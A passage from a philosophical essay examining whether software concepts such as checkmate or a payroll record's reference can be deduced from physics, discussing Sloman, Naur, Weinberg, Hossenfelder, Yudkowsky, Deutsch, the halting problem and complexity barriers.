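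### Concepts that physics lacks

Sloman's example is checkmate, which he says is not a physical concept and has no definition in physical terms. Nor do the laws of chess follow from those of physics: "Chess could change while physics remained the same." This happened in the late fifteenth century, when players replaced the queen's single-square diagonal move with its present long moves, and some positions that had not been checkmate became checkmate.

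The history of the queen proves only that the laws of physics alone do not define checkmate. The laws and all the physical facts together might still define it, because players who follow different rules are in different physical states. Sloman's claim about adding a description of the machine therefore needs more support.

Checkmate can be defined physically for a single machine. Suppose a chess program stores each position in a few hundred memory cells. Someone who knows the storage scheme and the rules could list every pattern of voltages that encodes a checkmate, and the list would be extremely long but finite. Because of multiple realisability, the list would be useless for a phone that stores positions differently, or for a wooden board. The different versions share a structure rather than anything physical, as Schweizer says of Turing machines (the standard mathematical model of a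 computer). Sloman adds that a familiar virtual machine might one day have physical implementations that nobody has thought of. A definition of checkmate that covered all of them would be an open-ended list, and nobody could decide what belonged on it without already knowing the rules of chess.

Programmers create this gap on purpose. In *Abstractions and implementations*, the computer scientist Russ Abbott gives the example of a data type for the colour of a traffic light. The programmer declares the values red, yellow and green, and leaves the compiler to choose the bits that represent them. Another of his examples is the stack, a store in which the last item to go in is the first to come out. It is defined by equations, including one under which adding an item and then removing it leaves the stack unchanged. Anything that satisfies the equations is a stack, whether it is made of memory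 cells or cafeteria trays.

Even a simple relation such as "part of" can mean something different in a program than it does in the hardware. Sloman points out that two components of a virtual machine can each be part of the other, which is impossible for two physical objects. For instance, two lists can each contain the other because the memory cells for each list hold the address of the other, though neither group of cells lies inside the other. The program's "part of" relation still corresponds to something physical, namely the stored addresses.

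Engineers connect such levels every day without defining one in terms of the other. Scheutz (2014), in *Virtual Machines*, proposes a formal framework for this practice. He describes a virtual machine as an arrangement of interacting functional units and aims to define when one machine implements another, without requiring that the concepts of one reduce to those of the other. In the simplest case, an implementation pairs physical states with program states so that their steps match. We can use such a pairing to find which memory cells hold the balance in a particular bank's computer, but we can't learn from it what a balance is.

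If a framework like Scheutz's succeeds, it removes one argument for definitions, that the connection between hardware and software would be a mystery without them. But the framework doesn't help someone who has only the physics, because pairing the states of the two machines requires descriptions of both. The missing vocabulary is therefore a stronger objection to *discovering* the conceptual model from the physics than to linking it with the hardware once someone has it.

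### What the symbols refer to

A payroll program reads 40 from one group of memory cells and 15 from another, multiplies them, and writes 600 to a third. For the firm, these numbers are hours worked, pounds per hour, and the pay due to an employee called Maria Lopez. The same voltages could record the length, width and area of a car park. Storing her name in the record does not determine whom it is about, because other people are also called Maria Lopez. It is about this employee because the firm created it when it hired her and uses it to pay her.

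Suppose that she resigned this morning and nobody has told the payroll office. A cell that marks her as employed has become inaccurate, although its voltage hasn't changed. Sloman similarly argues that a true belief about a distant object can become false without the believer knowing. He follows the philosopher P. F. Strawson in holding that what a symbol refers to depends partly on its user's spatial and causal relations to the thing referred to.

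In each of these pairs of cases, the computer's entire physical state and the physical laws are the same. The pairs prove more than the history of the queen does, because they show that no physical description of the computer alone could reveal whom the record is about or whether it is true. They do not show this for a description that includes the payroll office and Maria Lopez, and Sloman himself concludes that part of the implementation is in the environment. But "hired" and "pays" are no more terms of physics than "employee" is, so someone using the wider description would have to find these relations among the movements of people and paper, and would face the problem of missing vocabulary again.

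In *Programming as Theory Building*, the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur (1985) argues that the connection between a program and the world exists in the minds of programmers. He considers their main product to be a "theory", a word he takes from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, rather than the program text. Having a theory in this sense means being able to do something intelligently and also to explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. A programmer who has the theory of a payroll program can say what any part of the text corresponds to in the firm's affairs. The programmer can also say where the program deals with a given part of those affairs, such as overtime or parental leave, or why it doesn't. Naur adds that only someone who understands the wider world can decide which parts of it are relevant to the program.

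Naur supports this with experience from industry. One group of programmers wrote a compiler, and a second group set out to extend it to a slightly larger language. The second group had the full program text, with notes and long discussions of the design. Even so, in several major cases it proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's simple structure, while the first group immediately saw how to make the changes within that structure. Other programmers later took over the compiler without the first group's help, and after about ten years the original structure was still visible but no longer effective. Naur also describes a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring factories. Programmers who had worked on it since the design stage found faults using their own knowledge and the annotated program text, while groups that had only the documentation and some guidance repeatedly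 ran into difficulties.

These cases are better evidence about a program's design than about what it refers to. The second group knew it was working on a compiler, and with advice it wrote the one it wanted. But it did not learn from the documents why the program was built as it was or how best to change it. The cases also show only that people found the theory hard to recover, and leave open whether anyone could have recovered it.

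Naur makes the stronger claim that re-establishing a program's theory from its documentation alone is "strictly impossible". His reason is that having a theory involves recognising similarities between situations in the world, and that no set of rules can express these similarities, just as none can express the similarity between two faces or two tunes. He asserts this rather than proving it. A few lines later he makes the more modest claim that trying to revive a theory would be costly and might produce one that differs from the original. On that reading, the problem is that several theories can fit the same text.

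Some of the things a program refers to are inside the machine. Sloman allows that a virtual machine for the programming language Prolog may refer only to its own symbols and operations. Abbott's more familiar example is a word processor, whose code defines exactly what counts as a word or a paragraph, though users may disagree with the definitions. Someone who studied the code thoroughly could find out whether it counts "well-known" as one word or two. The argument from reference is weak for concepts like these, which the program itself makes precise, and much stronger for concepts like employees and bank accounts.

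### One circuit, two readings

Reference concerns what the numbers are about. The third reason for the fourth premise casts doubt even on the claim that we can deduce from physics which numbers the machine is working on. The standard example is a gate that computes "and" if high voltage means 1 and "or" if high voltage means 0. The gate is physically identical in both cases, but the logical operation is different.

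Supporters of the *semantic view of computation* argue from such examples that what a device computes depends on what its states represent. On this view, the gate does not compute "and" until something makes high voltage stand for 1. Physics would then determine neither which computation takes place nor what the program is about. Opponents hold that the gate has one fixed pattern of behaviour, which is called "and" or "or" depending on how the voltages are labelled.

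*Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* (2026) defends a version of the opposing view by separating interpretation from implementation. An observer who calls a voltage "1" interprets it. Whether that voltage opens a gate, drives another transistor or changes what a memory cell stores is a fact about the device that the label does not affect. The paper argues only that an observer's labels are unnecessary. It does not claim to refute every semantic view, and it mentions the worry, which Mark Sprevak raised in 2010, that a device's relations to its environment may help determine what it computes.

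Even for a single gate, changing the labels can produce only some logical functions. A truth table with two inputs and one output can take sixteen forms. If we can choose the meaning of high and low separately for each of the three wires, the gate fits exactly the eight forms in which one row has a different output from the other three. These include "and", "or", "nand" and "nor". No choice of labels turns the gate into "exclusive or", whose output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, because two rows of that table have output 1 and two have output 0.

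The constraint becomes stronger in a larger circuit. The voltages for 3 + 5 = 8 in the four-column adder can also be read with high voltage as 0 and low voltage as 1:

| Reading | First number | Second number | Carry in | Sum out | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| high means 1 | 0011 (3) | 0101 (5) | 0 | 1000 (8) | 0 |
| high means 0 | 1100 (12) | 1010 (10) | 1 | 0111 (7) | 1 |

The second row is also correct addition. The inputs 12, 10 and 1 add up to 23, and the output is 7 with a carry of 1 out of the leftmost column, which is worth 16. The gates have changed from "and" to "or" and from "nand" to "nor", but the circuit as a whole is still an adder.

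This is not a coincidence of these particular numbers. Swapping the digits of a four-digit binary number *n* gives 15 − *n*, and swapping a single carry digit *c* gives 1 − *c*. The swapped inputs therefore add up to

*(15 − a) + (15 − b) + (1 − c) = 31 − (a + b + c).*

The four sum digits and the carry out form a five-digit binary number, *a + b + c*. Swapping its 0s and 1s gives 31 − (*a + b + c*), which for every input equals the sum of the swapped inputs, (15 − *a*) + (15 − *b*) + (1 − *c*). Someone who knew only the voltages could establish that the circuit adds, but not whether it had just added 3 and 5 or 12, 10 and 1.

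Other readings do not produce addition. For example, if high still means 1 but the digits are read in the opposite order, the inputs become 12 and 10 and the output becomes 1, with no carry. The carries physically run from right to left, so the rightmost digit must be the least significant. The swapped reading, in which high means 0, is less natural if the designer has permanently connected the first carry wire to 0 volts, as in a circuit that only adds two numbers. That wire would then always mean 1, and the circuit would compute *a + b + 1*.

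A multiplier rules out the swapped reading. Given 0011 (3) and 0101 (5), it outputs 00001111 (15). If the 0s and 1s are swapped, the inputs become 12 and 10, whose product is 120, but the output becomes 11110000, which is 240. A physicist studying a processor that adds and multiplies on the same wires therefore has good grounds for preferring one reading.

In an ordinary processor, the same bits can represent different numbers. Many programs treat the four bits 1000 as −8 instead of 8, and 1111 as −1 instead of 15. The same adder works for both conventions because they give the same bits for every sum. They differ when the program compares numbers, since 15 is greater than 1 but −1 is not. Processors have separate instructions for the two kinds of comparison, so the instructions that later handle a number can show how the program treats it. Sloman observes that the same sequence of bit operations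 can implement different processes depending on context, but in a case like this the context is in other instructions on the same machine.

However, pounds and litres add in the same way, so no amount of arithmetic can show which of them a program's numbers stand for. Richer programs have more distinctive structures, and it would be hard to find another subject that fits every rule in a chess program, though someone could invent a war game in which sixteen units a side moved exactly as chess pieces do. The argument from multiple readings is therefore limited. A machine's physical structure rules out nearly all conceptual models, but it does not determine which of the models that share that structure is the program's.

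### Whether any object runs any program

Some philosophers have argued that structure does not constrain the reading at all. Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that every ordinary object implements every abstract machine of a certain simple kind, and John Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running a word processor. In an argument of Putnam's type, a program goes through the states A, B and A again. Over the same three seconds, a rock goes through the physical states *r₁*, *r₂* and *r₃*, which differ slightly because its atoms keep moving. If we define A as "*r₁* or *r₃*" and B as "*r₂*", the rock has gone from A to B to A and has therefore run the program.

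If this counted as running a program, every physical process would fit every conceptual model, so the fourth premise would be trivially true. But this would also undermine the argument, because there would be no fact about which model a laptop implements, and so no such fact that physics could fail to determine. Jacques Mallah notes that without a proper restriction on such mappings, we could not characterise systems by the computations they implement.

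The usual restriction is that a mapping must match the object's causal structure. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* requires that intervening on a system's mechanisms systematically changes its later states. A sequence of states that someone can match to a computation afterwards is not enough. The adder passes this test because changing its second input from 0101 to 0110 changes its output from 1000 to 1001, as it should for 3 + 6. The mapping for the rock covers only what happened and doesn't specify what a different input would produce, and whoever made it had to know the program's run in advance.

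Someone who claims that the rock computes could extend the list to cover what the rock would do if it were warmed or knocked. Mallah therefore proposes a further condition, which uses information-based criteria to require that the parts of a structured state be independent. The adder's two numbers are on separate sets of wires, and an engineer can change either number without changing the other. But if someone declares that the rock's total state means "the first number is 3 and the second is 5", no part of the rock holds the 3.

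The causal restriction also helps with cases that seem to depend more on the observer. An essay in The New Atlantis describes a computing machine whose tape has both magnetic and colour properties, and says that the scheme connecting the hardware to the software determines which properties matter. In a working machine, however, the reading head responds to either magnetism or colour, and an engineer can find out which by repainting the tape.

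The other case is the threshold for reading a voltage as 1 rather than 0. *Grounded Computation & Consciousness* (2024) argues that moving this threshold from 0.5 volts to 0.25, without changing the hardware, could produce a vastly different interpretation of what the machine had computed. This is an exaggeration for a cell made of two inverters. Its voltage settles close to 0 or close to the supply voltage, so both thresholds give the same digit except briefly, while the cell is switching.

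The threshold does matter for some possible devices. Suppose a device has three stable levels, and its output is high when both inputs are high, low when both are low, and in the middle otherwise. The device computes "and" if the middle level counts as low, and "or" if it counts as high. Both readings respect the device's causal structure and remain correct under any intervention. So the restriction to causal structure rules out the rock and the wall, but it does not guarantee a unique answer for every device. Sloman is suitably cautious, saying that a working physical machine *sometimes* guarantees the existence of a certain virtual machine, and that this is not just a matter of arbitrary interpretation.

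### Reading the software from the hardware

If structure rules out most readings, someone who observed a computer closely enough might be able to work out what it was doing. In *Can Psychological Software Be Reduced to Physiological Hardware?* (1991), the philosopher Patrick Suppes doubted that physical observation of even a relatively simple digital computer would let us infer, in detail and without a high degree of error, what it was computing at the level of its software. His main subject is the brain, and he thinks that if we cannot do this for a machine we designed, we have little hope of doing it for neurons.

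One of his reasons is that computations have no fixed location. A modern computer places a program in memory according to what else is running, and may move it later. Another is that we can separate software from hardware only because we know what people deliberately did to program the machine. Once loaded, a program is part of the computer's physical organisation and is hard to distinguish from the hardware on purely physical grounds.

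The first reason is weaker than it looks, because the computer has to find its data after moving them and so keeps a physical record of where they are. An observer with a complete record of the voltages would have that information too, although it would be hard to recognise. The second reason is better, since an observer who did not know that the machine was programmable would have to discover that some of its voltages are instructions. But the decoder responds to instructions differently from data, so they do have a distinctive role.

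Suppes also compares software concepts to random variables in probability theory, where the same variables are consistent with many underlying spaces of outcomes. This shows that we cannot deduce a unique piece of hardware from the software, which is multiple realisability again. The comparison is irrelevant to the reductionist claim that we can deduce the software from the hardware.

He claims only that reduction is impossible relative to a given set of observable quantities and methods of observation, and says he is not offering an *a priori* argument that would still hold a thousand years from now. He thinks one could formalise the claim for simple examples, but does not do so. His doubt is therefore a forecast about what scientists can find out with methods like those of 1991, and is compatible with strong reductionism.

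Abbott reaches a similar conclusion by describing the levels between a voltage and a document. Microsoft Word exists as code in a programming language. Programmers think of that code as instructions to an abstract machine, which nobody builds. A compiler typically translates the code into instructions for a virtual machine, and other software carries these out on a particular physical computer made of logic gates and circuits. Web pages also need a browser and usually several libraries. Abbott considers it virtually impossible for anyone to watch the bits or voltages and understand how they correspond to operations on words and paragraphs.

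Each translation is mechanical, so the number of levels makes the task long rather than impossible. A better reason for Abbott's conclusion is that translation loses information. A compiler can discard the programmer's names once it has assigned memory cells to them, so `c = a + b` and `pay = wages + bonus` can become the same four instructions. Someone working back from the instructions could recover the addition, but would have to guess that it was about wages.

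### Explaining a law and entailing it

Abbott does not think any of this threatens physics. He calls downward causation a "zombie idea" and says that nothing would happen at any level if the lowest level stopped working. He proposes separating two claims that he thinks physicists conflate. The first is that someone can explain in lower-level terms how nature produces any higher-level regularity that people have found. The second is that someone could prove every higher-level law as a theorem from the fundamental laws. Abbott accepts the first claim but rejects the second, because it would require people to invent the higher-level laws as well as prove them. He asks how anyone could derive the law of supply and demand from fundamental physics.

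Abbott uses the distinction to reconcile Anderson with the physicist Steven Weinberg, a prominent defender of reductionism. Weinberg once explained that the angles of a triangle made of sticks or pencil lines add up to 180 degrees because gravity at the Earth's surface is too weak to curve space much. Abbott infers that, for Weinberg, physics determines where in nature the theorems of geometry apply but does not prove them. By the same reasoning, physics would explain why a particular arrangement of transistors obeys the rules of addition, but would not yield the rules themselves.

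This reading makes Weinberg's position easier to defend, but he probably would not have accepted it. At a workshop in 2012, another participant asked him whether he meant only that higher-level laws must be compatible with lower-level ones. He answered, "No, I mean entailment." He also conceded at the workshop that someone who followed every particle in a glass of water would still miss the idea of its temperature. He evidently saw no conflict between the two statements, because he took entailment to be a relation between the laws themselves, whether or not anyone has the concepts needed to notice it.

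## Replies from those who hold that deduction is possible in principle

Weinberg explained what he meant by reductionism long before that workshop, in a 1995 essay for The New York Review of Books. He asks readers to picture every principle of science as a dot on a huge chart, with arrows running into each dot from the principles that explain it. He thinks the history of science shows that the arrows all connect and lead back to a common source, a small set of fundamental laws, rather than forming a separate clump for each independent science. Theories about cold fronts are further from this source than theories about air and water, and are in principle mathematical consequences of those theories.

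Weinberg separates reductionism as a research programme, which may not suit meteorologists, from reductionism as a view of nature, in which no law of weather is logically independent of physics. He holds the second view without expecting anyone to forecast the weather from particle physics, and he can accept that the concept of a cold front is useful.

Weinberg makes an exception for historical accidents, such as the size of the Earth and its orbit. The rules of chess are surely historical accidents too, so Sloman's remark that chess could change while physics stayed the same is no objection to Weinberg. But Weinberg's chart doesn't explain why the queen moves as it does.

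### Why nobody has to do the derivation

The physicist Sabine Hossenfelder argues that such deductions exist even where nobody can carry them out. Her example in *What is emergence?* (2020) is the conductivity of a metal. A single electron has no conductivity, but the metal's conductivity is only weakly emergent because it follows from how the metal's atoms and electrons interact. She knows of no real example of strong emergence, and thinks any example would conflict with the standard model, the current theory of elementary particles.

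A reader of the post objected that physicists have no accepted theory of high-temperature superconductors. The reply was that a superconductor is made of particles and the standard model is the theory of those particles, so it already implies whatever the superconductor does, whether or not anyone can calculate it. Another reader asked why "not derivable from the standard model" should mean "the standard model is wrong". This follows if the theory gives an outcome, or a probability for each outcome, for every arrangement of particles, because there is then no behaviour left for anything else to determine. It would not follow if the theory left some outcomes open. *What Emergence Can Possibly Mean* (2024) likewise concludes that if the microscopic theory is causally closed, it has no room for the new entities that strong emergence requires.

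In *Do we need a radical reappraisal of the nature of physical law?*, a review of Hossenfelder's book *Existential Physics*, Prisco (2022) suggests that if the microscopic laws allow several outcomes, another law could determine which one occurs without violating them. However, quantum theory fixes how often each outcome should occur. A law that regularly favoured one outcome would change those frequencies and so conflict with quantum theory. If the law never changed the frequencies, its effects would be indistinguishable from chance.

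Another reviewer of the book, in Physics Today's *A physicist gets philosophical*, raises entanglement. The joint state of two entangled quantum systems is not a product of one state for each, so the whole is more than the sum of its parts. This is a good objection to what Weinberg calls petty reductionism, the view that things behave as they do because of the properties of their constituents. It does not affect his grand reductionism, which traces everything to universal laws, because the laws of quantum theory apply to the joint state. In *What is Reductionism?* (2020), Hossenfelder similarly distinguishes taking things apart from deriving one theory from another.

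Her argument works well for anything one can describe as the movement of particles or charge. Zero resistance qualifies because an engineer can measure it with a current and a voltage. But the argument doesn't show that a theory of particles implies statements about checkmate, because such a theory has no term for checkmate.

### Levels as features of maps

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky does not think deduction fails because physics lacks words for higher-level things. In *Reductionism*, a 2008 blog post, he compares two computer models of a Boeing 747. One, an aerodynamic model, represents the wings and the airflow, and may not represent quarks at all. The other, which nobody could build in practice, represents only elementary particle fields and fundamental forces. It would have no separate entry for the wings, but someone could work out their position from it. Yudkowsky concludes that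 the aeroplane itself has only one level, the most basic, that multiple levels exist only in our maps of it, and that the laws of physics contain no extra causes corresponding to wings or lift.

This is a good reply to Ellis and Drossel, who treat the program as a further cause. It is less effective against Sloman, who already accepts that physics has no causal gaps and asks whether someone can get from one description to another. Yudkowsky's observer finds the wings easily because he has seen aeroplanes. Someone who had never seen one could still notice two long, rigid surfaces that deflect air downward, and might invent the idea of a wing. A payroll record has no comparable shape or effect on its surroundings that would help someone guess it is about wages.

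Yudkowsky's *Angry Atoms*, from the same series, deals with a case closer to software. Our ancestors, he writes, could not have seen how little billiard balls could add up to an angry person who plots revenge. A programmer who can make a chess-playing machine out of matter knows how to begin such an explanation. For each possible move, the machine works out the opponent's possible replies, its own answers to those, and so on. It scores the furthest positions it reaches, for instance by counting the pieces. It then works backward, assuming that each side picks its best move, and plays the move that leads to the best result. It can do all this without a little chess piece carved on any of its transistors.

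He calls this "a genuine step toward crossing the gap" and does not claim that the programmer has crossed it. He also admits that nobody can visualise how transistors add up to chess, because there are too many transistors and moves. The programmer has shown that matter is enough for playing chess. But the programmer started with the rules of the game and chose which voltages would represent a knight. The programmer therefore had the bridge principles for that machine from the outset, while someone who had only the finished machine would have to find them.

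Hossenfelder compares strong emergence to a photographic mosaic, a large picture made of many small photographs. Nobody could guess the picture from a pile of the photographs, but she dismisses the case as unnatural because a designer started with the picture and chose photographs to fit it. Programs also have designers, so the analogy fits them better than she may have intended. But people can see the picture in the finished mosaic without the designer's plan, so something that needs a designer can still be deducible from the finished arrangement.

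Computer scientist Edward Yang, in *Measurement, quantification and reduction*, thinks software is unusually well suited to deduction. He writes that "many aspects" of a system's final behaviour follow from its lowest-level details, and that the only trouble is that this is too complex for a human. In natural science, he notes, researchers expect simpler and more unified principles as they go deeper, but a programmer who goes from source code down to machine instructions finds more detail and less order. The lower-level account is complete but much harder to use, so software is one of the worst cases for explanation even though it is the best case for deduction. Yang adds that programmers still have to go down a level when an abstraction "leaks", meaning that a detail it was supposed to hide affects the result.

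### Deutsch and the universal computer

The physicist David Deutsch thinks some exact laws about large things may not follow from laws about small ones. In *Constructor Theory* (2012), he accepts that many do, including the gas laws, which follow approximately, and the law of motion for a body's centre of mass, which follows exactly. But he thinks the second law of thermodynamics appears to be exact without following from laws about small things. He proposes basing physics on statements about which tasks are possible and which are impossible, instead of on laws of motion and a starting state.

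Hossenfelder discussed one of Deutsch's examples, the existence of a universal computer, in an interview with Robert Lawrence Kuhn that a blogger partly transcribed in *Sabine Hossenfelder on reductionism* (2022). A universal computer is a single machine that can do any computation, given the right program and enough memory. Deutsch insists in *Deutsch Files II* that its universality is a matter of physics and not of logic. Hossenfelder agrees that nobody would express the existence of such a computer as a law about elementary particles, but she sees no conflict with reductionism. She says that if someone had derived the large-scale theory from the microscopic one, the result would be too difficult to use, so physicists would restate it with assumptions in large-scale terms, one of which could be that universal computers exist. The restated theory would not mention particles, but it would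 still be derivable from a theory that did. She thinks a good enough physicist could perhaps start from string theory, a speculative theory of the smallest constituents of matter, and prove that it gives rise to a universal computer.

Her answer shows that a higher-level theory can be self-contained and still be derivable. It does not show that the derivation exists, so her "perhaps" is appropriate. For computers, though, most of the derivation is familiar. Physics allows transistors, four transistors make a NAND gate, and NAND gates with memory cells can carry out any computation that fits in the memory. "Universal" also has a mathematical definition, so this proof doesn't depend on concepts like "employee" or "bank".

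Deducing the universality of computers from the known laws would probably not satisfy Deutsch. It would show that those laws permit universal computers, but he wants the laws, and even the state of the early universe, to be constrained by principles about what is possible. Both sides could accept the deduction and still disagree about which statements are fundamental.

### A simulation of a chess club

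Reductionists can also use a premise from Deutsch, who holds, according to Edge's *Constructor Theory*, that a universal quantum computer could simulate any other finite physical object as accurately as one likes. It could, for example, simulate a chess club, including the laptop on the table, the players, the programmers who wrote the chess program, and everything around them for the past few centuries. The simulation would contain only particles and fields, but it would give every move on the laptop's screen, or the correct probability of each if quantum chance matters, so deduction in the sense of prediction would have succeeded completely.

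It is less clear that anyone would find the concept of a legal move in the simulation. The philosopher Mary Midgley raised a similar problem with the sentence "George was allowed home from prison at last on Sunday", asking how the language of physics would convey "allowed" or "Sunday". Weinberg replied that he knew of no physicist trying to use physics for that, but he thought science could in principle explain all of George's behaviour, including what he says about how he feels. On that view, the simulation would show a guard opening a door and George walking out, with both men making the right sounds. "Allowed" means more than this, since George could also walk out through an open door while escaping.

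The legal moves in chess also differ from the moves players make. Players hardly ever promote a pawn to a bishop, though it is legal, and beginners sometimes leave their king in check, which is illegal, without either player noticing. An analyst who counted the moves in the simulation would get both cases wrong. The analyst could do better by restarting the simulation with a player making the unusual move, and checking whether the opponent objects, whether someone fetches a rulebook, and whether the piece goes back. Moves that people reverse when they notice them would form a distinctive group, and the rules of chess would describe that group far more briefly than any list.

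Children learn the game in roughly this way, from light and sound, with a physical brain and much less evidence than the analyst has. This is strong evidence that someone could learn the concept from physical facts alone. But the child and the analyst both guess at a rule and test it, and the rule they settle on goes beyond the cases they have seen, so strictly they infer the concept rather than deduce it. The analyst also needs to recognise an objection as an objection, which takes ideas such as intention and mistake that, like legality, are not terms in physics. The simulation's user is in much the same position as Ellis's extraterrestrial, except that the user can see everything perfectly and replay the game.

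Someone who already has the relevant concept is better placed to make the deduction. The philosophers David Chalmers and Frank Jackson argued in *Conceptual Analysis and Reductive Explanation* (2001) that deduction across levels needs no explicit definitions. Few people can define knowledge, yet given a detailed enough story they can tell whether a character knows something. Likewise, a chess player who understood everything about the simulated club could tell which moves were legal without defining "legal" in terms of particles. If Chalmers and Jackson are right, the deduction isn't blocked just because nobody can define checkmate in physical terms. However, their starting point includes facts about conscious experience as well as physics. Their method also applies concepts that people already have, so it answers the easier version of the problem of definition but not the harder one, which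 is how to arrive at the concept.

The simulation also explains very little. To learn why the program sacrificed its queen, a user of the simulation would have to find the part of the memory where the program compares positions and work out what it is comparing, just as someone at the real laptop would.

### What no general method can decide

*The Architecture of Inter-Level Representation* (2026) objects that "derivable in principle" has no criterion, so a reductionist and an opponent can classify the same case differently and neither can show that the other is wrong. The theory of computation offers some criteria, because it has exact results about what a calculation could achieve with and without limits.

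The best-known result concerns the halting problem, which is to find a single method that takes any program and any input and always answers correctly whether the program would eventually stop. No such method exists. The usual proof, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, runs as follows:

1. Suppose that a program H solves the problem.
2. Write a program D that takes the text of any program P and asks H whether P would stop if it received its own text as input. If H answers yes, D runs forever. If H answers no, D stops.
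3. Give D its own text. If H answers that D will stop, D runs forever, and if H answers that it will not, D stops. Either way, H is wrong about D.

In 1951, the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice extended this result to almost every question about what programs do. His theorem covers any property that depends only on a program's input-output behaviour and that some programs have and others lack. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program doubles every number it is given. To find out whether some program P stops on an input *x*, we could write a new program that takes a number *n*, runs P on *x*, ignores the result, and then outputs 2*n*. The new program doubles every number if P stops on *x*, and otherwise never outputs anything. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

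Rice's theorem concerns what computer scientists call "semantic" properties, meaning properties of a program's behaviour, so it does not bear on whether a record is about Maria Lopez. It also rules out only a method that works for every program. For example, a program that counts down from a 300-digit number to zero will stop, and we can know this without running it.

These limits apply equally to physical and higher-level descriptions of a program. H fails even though it is given the program's complete text, in whatever language its author wrote it. The theorems limit what anyone can work out about a program's behaviour over unlimited time. They do not rule out short-term prediction, since running a program for a million steps shows what it does in those steps.

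The theorems also assume that programs can use unlimited memory, which no real computer has. A machine with *n* bits of memory, counting every bit that can affect what it does next, has 2ⁿ possible states. If it receives no further input and has no random parts, each state determines the next, so a machine that returns to an earlier state repeats the same cycle forever. A machine that has run for 2ⁿ steps without stopping must have returned to an earlier state. The halting problem can therefore be solved for such a real machine by running two copies, one at twice the speed of the other. Either the fast copy stops, or the two copies will at some later moment be in the same state, which proves that the machine is in a loop.

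The cost of this solution is absurd. A thousand bits is 125 bytes, about enough for a sentence of text, and has

*2¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 1.07 × 10³⁰¹*

possible states. The observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms and is about 4.4 × 10¹⁷ seconds old. If every atom had checked 10¹⁸ states a second since the Big Bang, together they would have checked about 4 × 10¹¹⁵, or less than one part in 10¹⁸⁵. Shortcuts exist for many programs, as with the countdown, but nobody can count on finding one.

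In *A Deductive Argument for Strong Emergence Based on The Halting Problem*, Murialdo, Céspedes and Cifuentes try to derive strong emergence from the amount of computation that deduction can require. They assume that the universe is a computer that can carry out only a finite number of steps. Working out whether some programs stop would then take more steps than the universe can carry out. A result published in 2021 shows that someone with modest resources could still check the answer that a program stops, by questioning several powerful parties who share entangled quantum particles but cannot communicate. A robot could be built to move one way if the answer passed the check and another way if it did not. Murialdo and colleagues argue that the robot's movement would partly depend on information that nobody could have derived from the bottom up.

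They claim only that such cases are plausible, and the difficult step is getting the answer into the universe. If a physical process in their universe computed the answer, it did so within the available number of steps, so the answer was derivable after all. If the answer turned up by chance, as in their example of minds assembled by random fluctuations, the robot is still responding to an ordinary physical message. They also concede that the later states may follow logically from the earlier ones, the laws and any random inputs. Their "strong emergence" is therefore compatible with Weinberg's entailment and rules out only a deduction that someone could complete inside the universe.

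### Codes that hide the connection

Herzog, Doerig and Sachse (2023), in *Why computational complexity may set impenetrable barriers for epistemic reductionism*, also attribute the obstacle to limited resources, but their argument does not depend on a special picture of the universe. They argue that even if everything is physical, the link between two levels could be so complicated that scientists could never find it.

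Herzog and colleagues imagine an animal that always moves its right limb when it sees red and its left limb when it sees green. Its brain has 60 neurons, each either active or inactive. Researchers record all 60 in thousands of trials and get a new pattern almost every time, with nothing obvious in common among the patterns for red. Recording all 2⁶⁰ possible patterns at one a second would take longer than the age of the universe. The researchers know the law that links colour to movement and can observe every neuron, but they cannot find out how the brain connects the two. Herzog and colleagues call this a complexity barrier and suggest that Huntington's disease might be a real case. The number of repeats of a short DNA sequence on chromosome 4 is a good guide to how early a patient will die, but nobody can predict this from the state of the brain, through which the gene has its effect.

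A barrier of this sort requires a code in which single neurons are uninformative. Herzog and colleagues illustrate this with two neurons, but their example is mistaken. The first neuron is active for every red patch and inactive for every green one, so it identifies the colour by itself. The example would work if the two neurons were in the same state for red patches and in different states for green ones, because neither neuron alone would then indicate the colour.

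A huge number of possible patterns need not stop researchers from finding the rule, because they may not have to see most of them. Suppose that the 60-neuron brain encodes red as an even number of active neurons within some unknown group, and green as an odd number. No part of the group carries any information about the colour by itself, but each recording gives the researchers one simple equation about which neurons are in the group. If the patterns vary at random, about seventy recordings will almost always be enough to identify the group, and a computer can solve the equations in an instant.

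The argument therefore depends on rules that are hard to learn in any form. Herzog and colleagues cite a theorem of Michael Kearns and Leslie Valiant from 1994, which shows that there are such rules if certain problems in number theory are as hard as mathematicians believe. Nobody has proved that they are. (The example in their own appendix, three "and" clauses joined by "or", is weaker. It is hard to learn only if the learner must state the rule in that form.)

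The theorem also concerns someone who learns from examples of patterns and the behaviour that goes with them, whereas an engineer can work from a circuit diagram. Herzog and colleagues consider the reply that scientists could study the connections between neurons, and answer that there are even more possible wirings than possible patterns of activity. Eight neurons, for example, can be wired in 2⁶⁴ ways. But a scientist can examine the animal's actual wiring without searching through all the possible ones. For eight neurons, that wiring consists of 64 facts about which neuron connects to which.

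Cryptography provides a better example for computers, because an observer can have the complete machine and still be unable to work out which numbers it is calculating with. Some encryption systems allow a computer to calculate with encrypted numbers without decrypting them. For example, in a small version of RSA, a widely used system, the firm that employs Maria Lopez publishes the numbers 3233 and 17. Anyone can then encrypt a number by raising it to the 17th power, dividing by 3233 and keeping the remainder.

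| Quantity | Number | Encrypted number |
|---|---|---|
| hours worked | 2 | 1752 |
| pounds per hour | 3 | 1211 |
| pay | 6 | 824 |

The firm sends 1752 and 1211 to an outside computer, which multiplies them, divides by 3233 and returns the remainder, 824. The firm decrypts this to 6, using a private number that it calculated from 53 and 61, the factors of 3233. The outside computer has worked out her pay, but the numbers 2, 3 and 6 were never in its memory.

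A physicist with a complete record of that computer and the two published numbers could still deduce the pay, because 6 is the only number below 3233 that encrypts to 824, and trying them all is quick. If the firm replaced 3233 with a number of more than 600 digits, there would be no known practical way to factor it with an ordinary computer. Practical systems for calculating with encrypted numbers use other mathematics, and they mix in random numbers so that an observer cannot identify a wage by encrypting every plausible one and comparing the results. In such cases the physical facts still determine what the machine has calculated, so the pay can be deduced in principle but not in practice.

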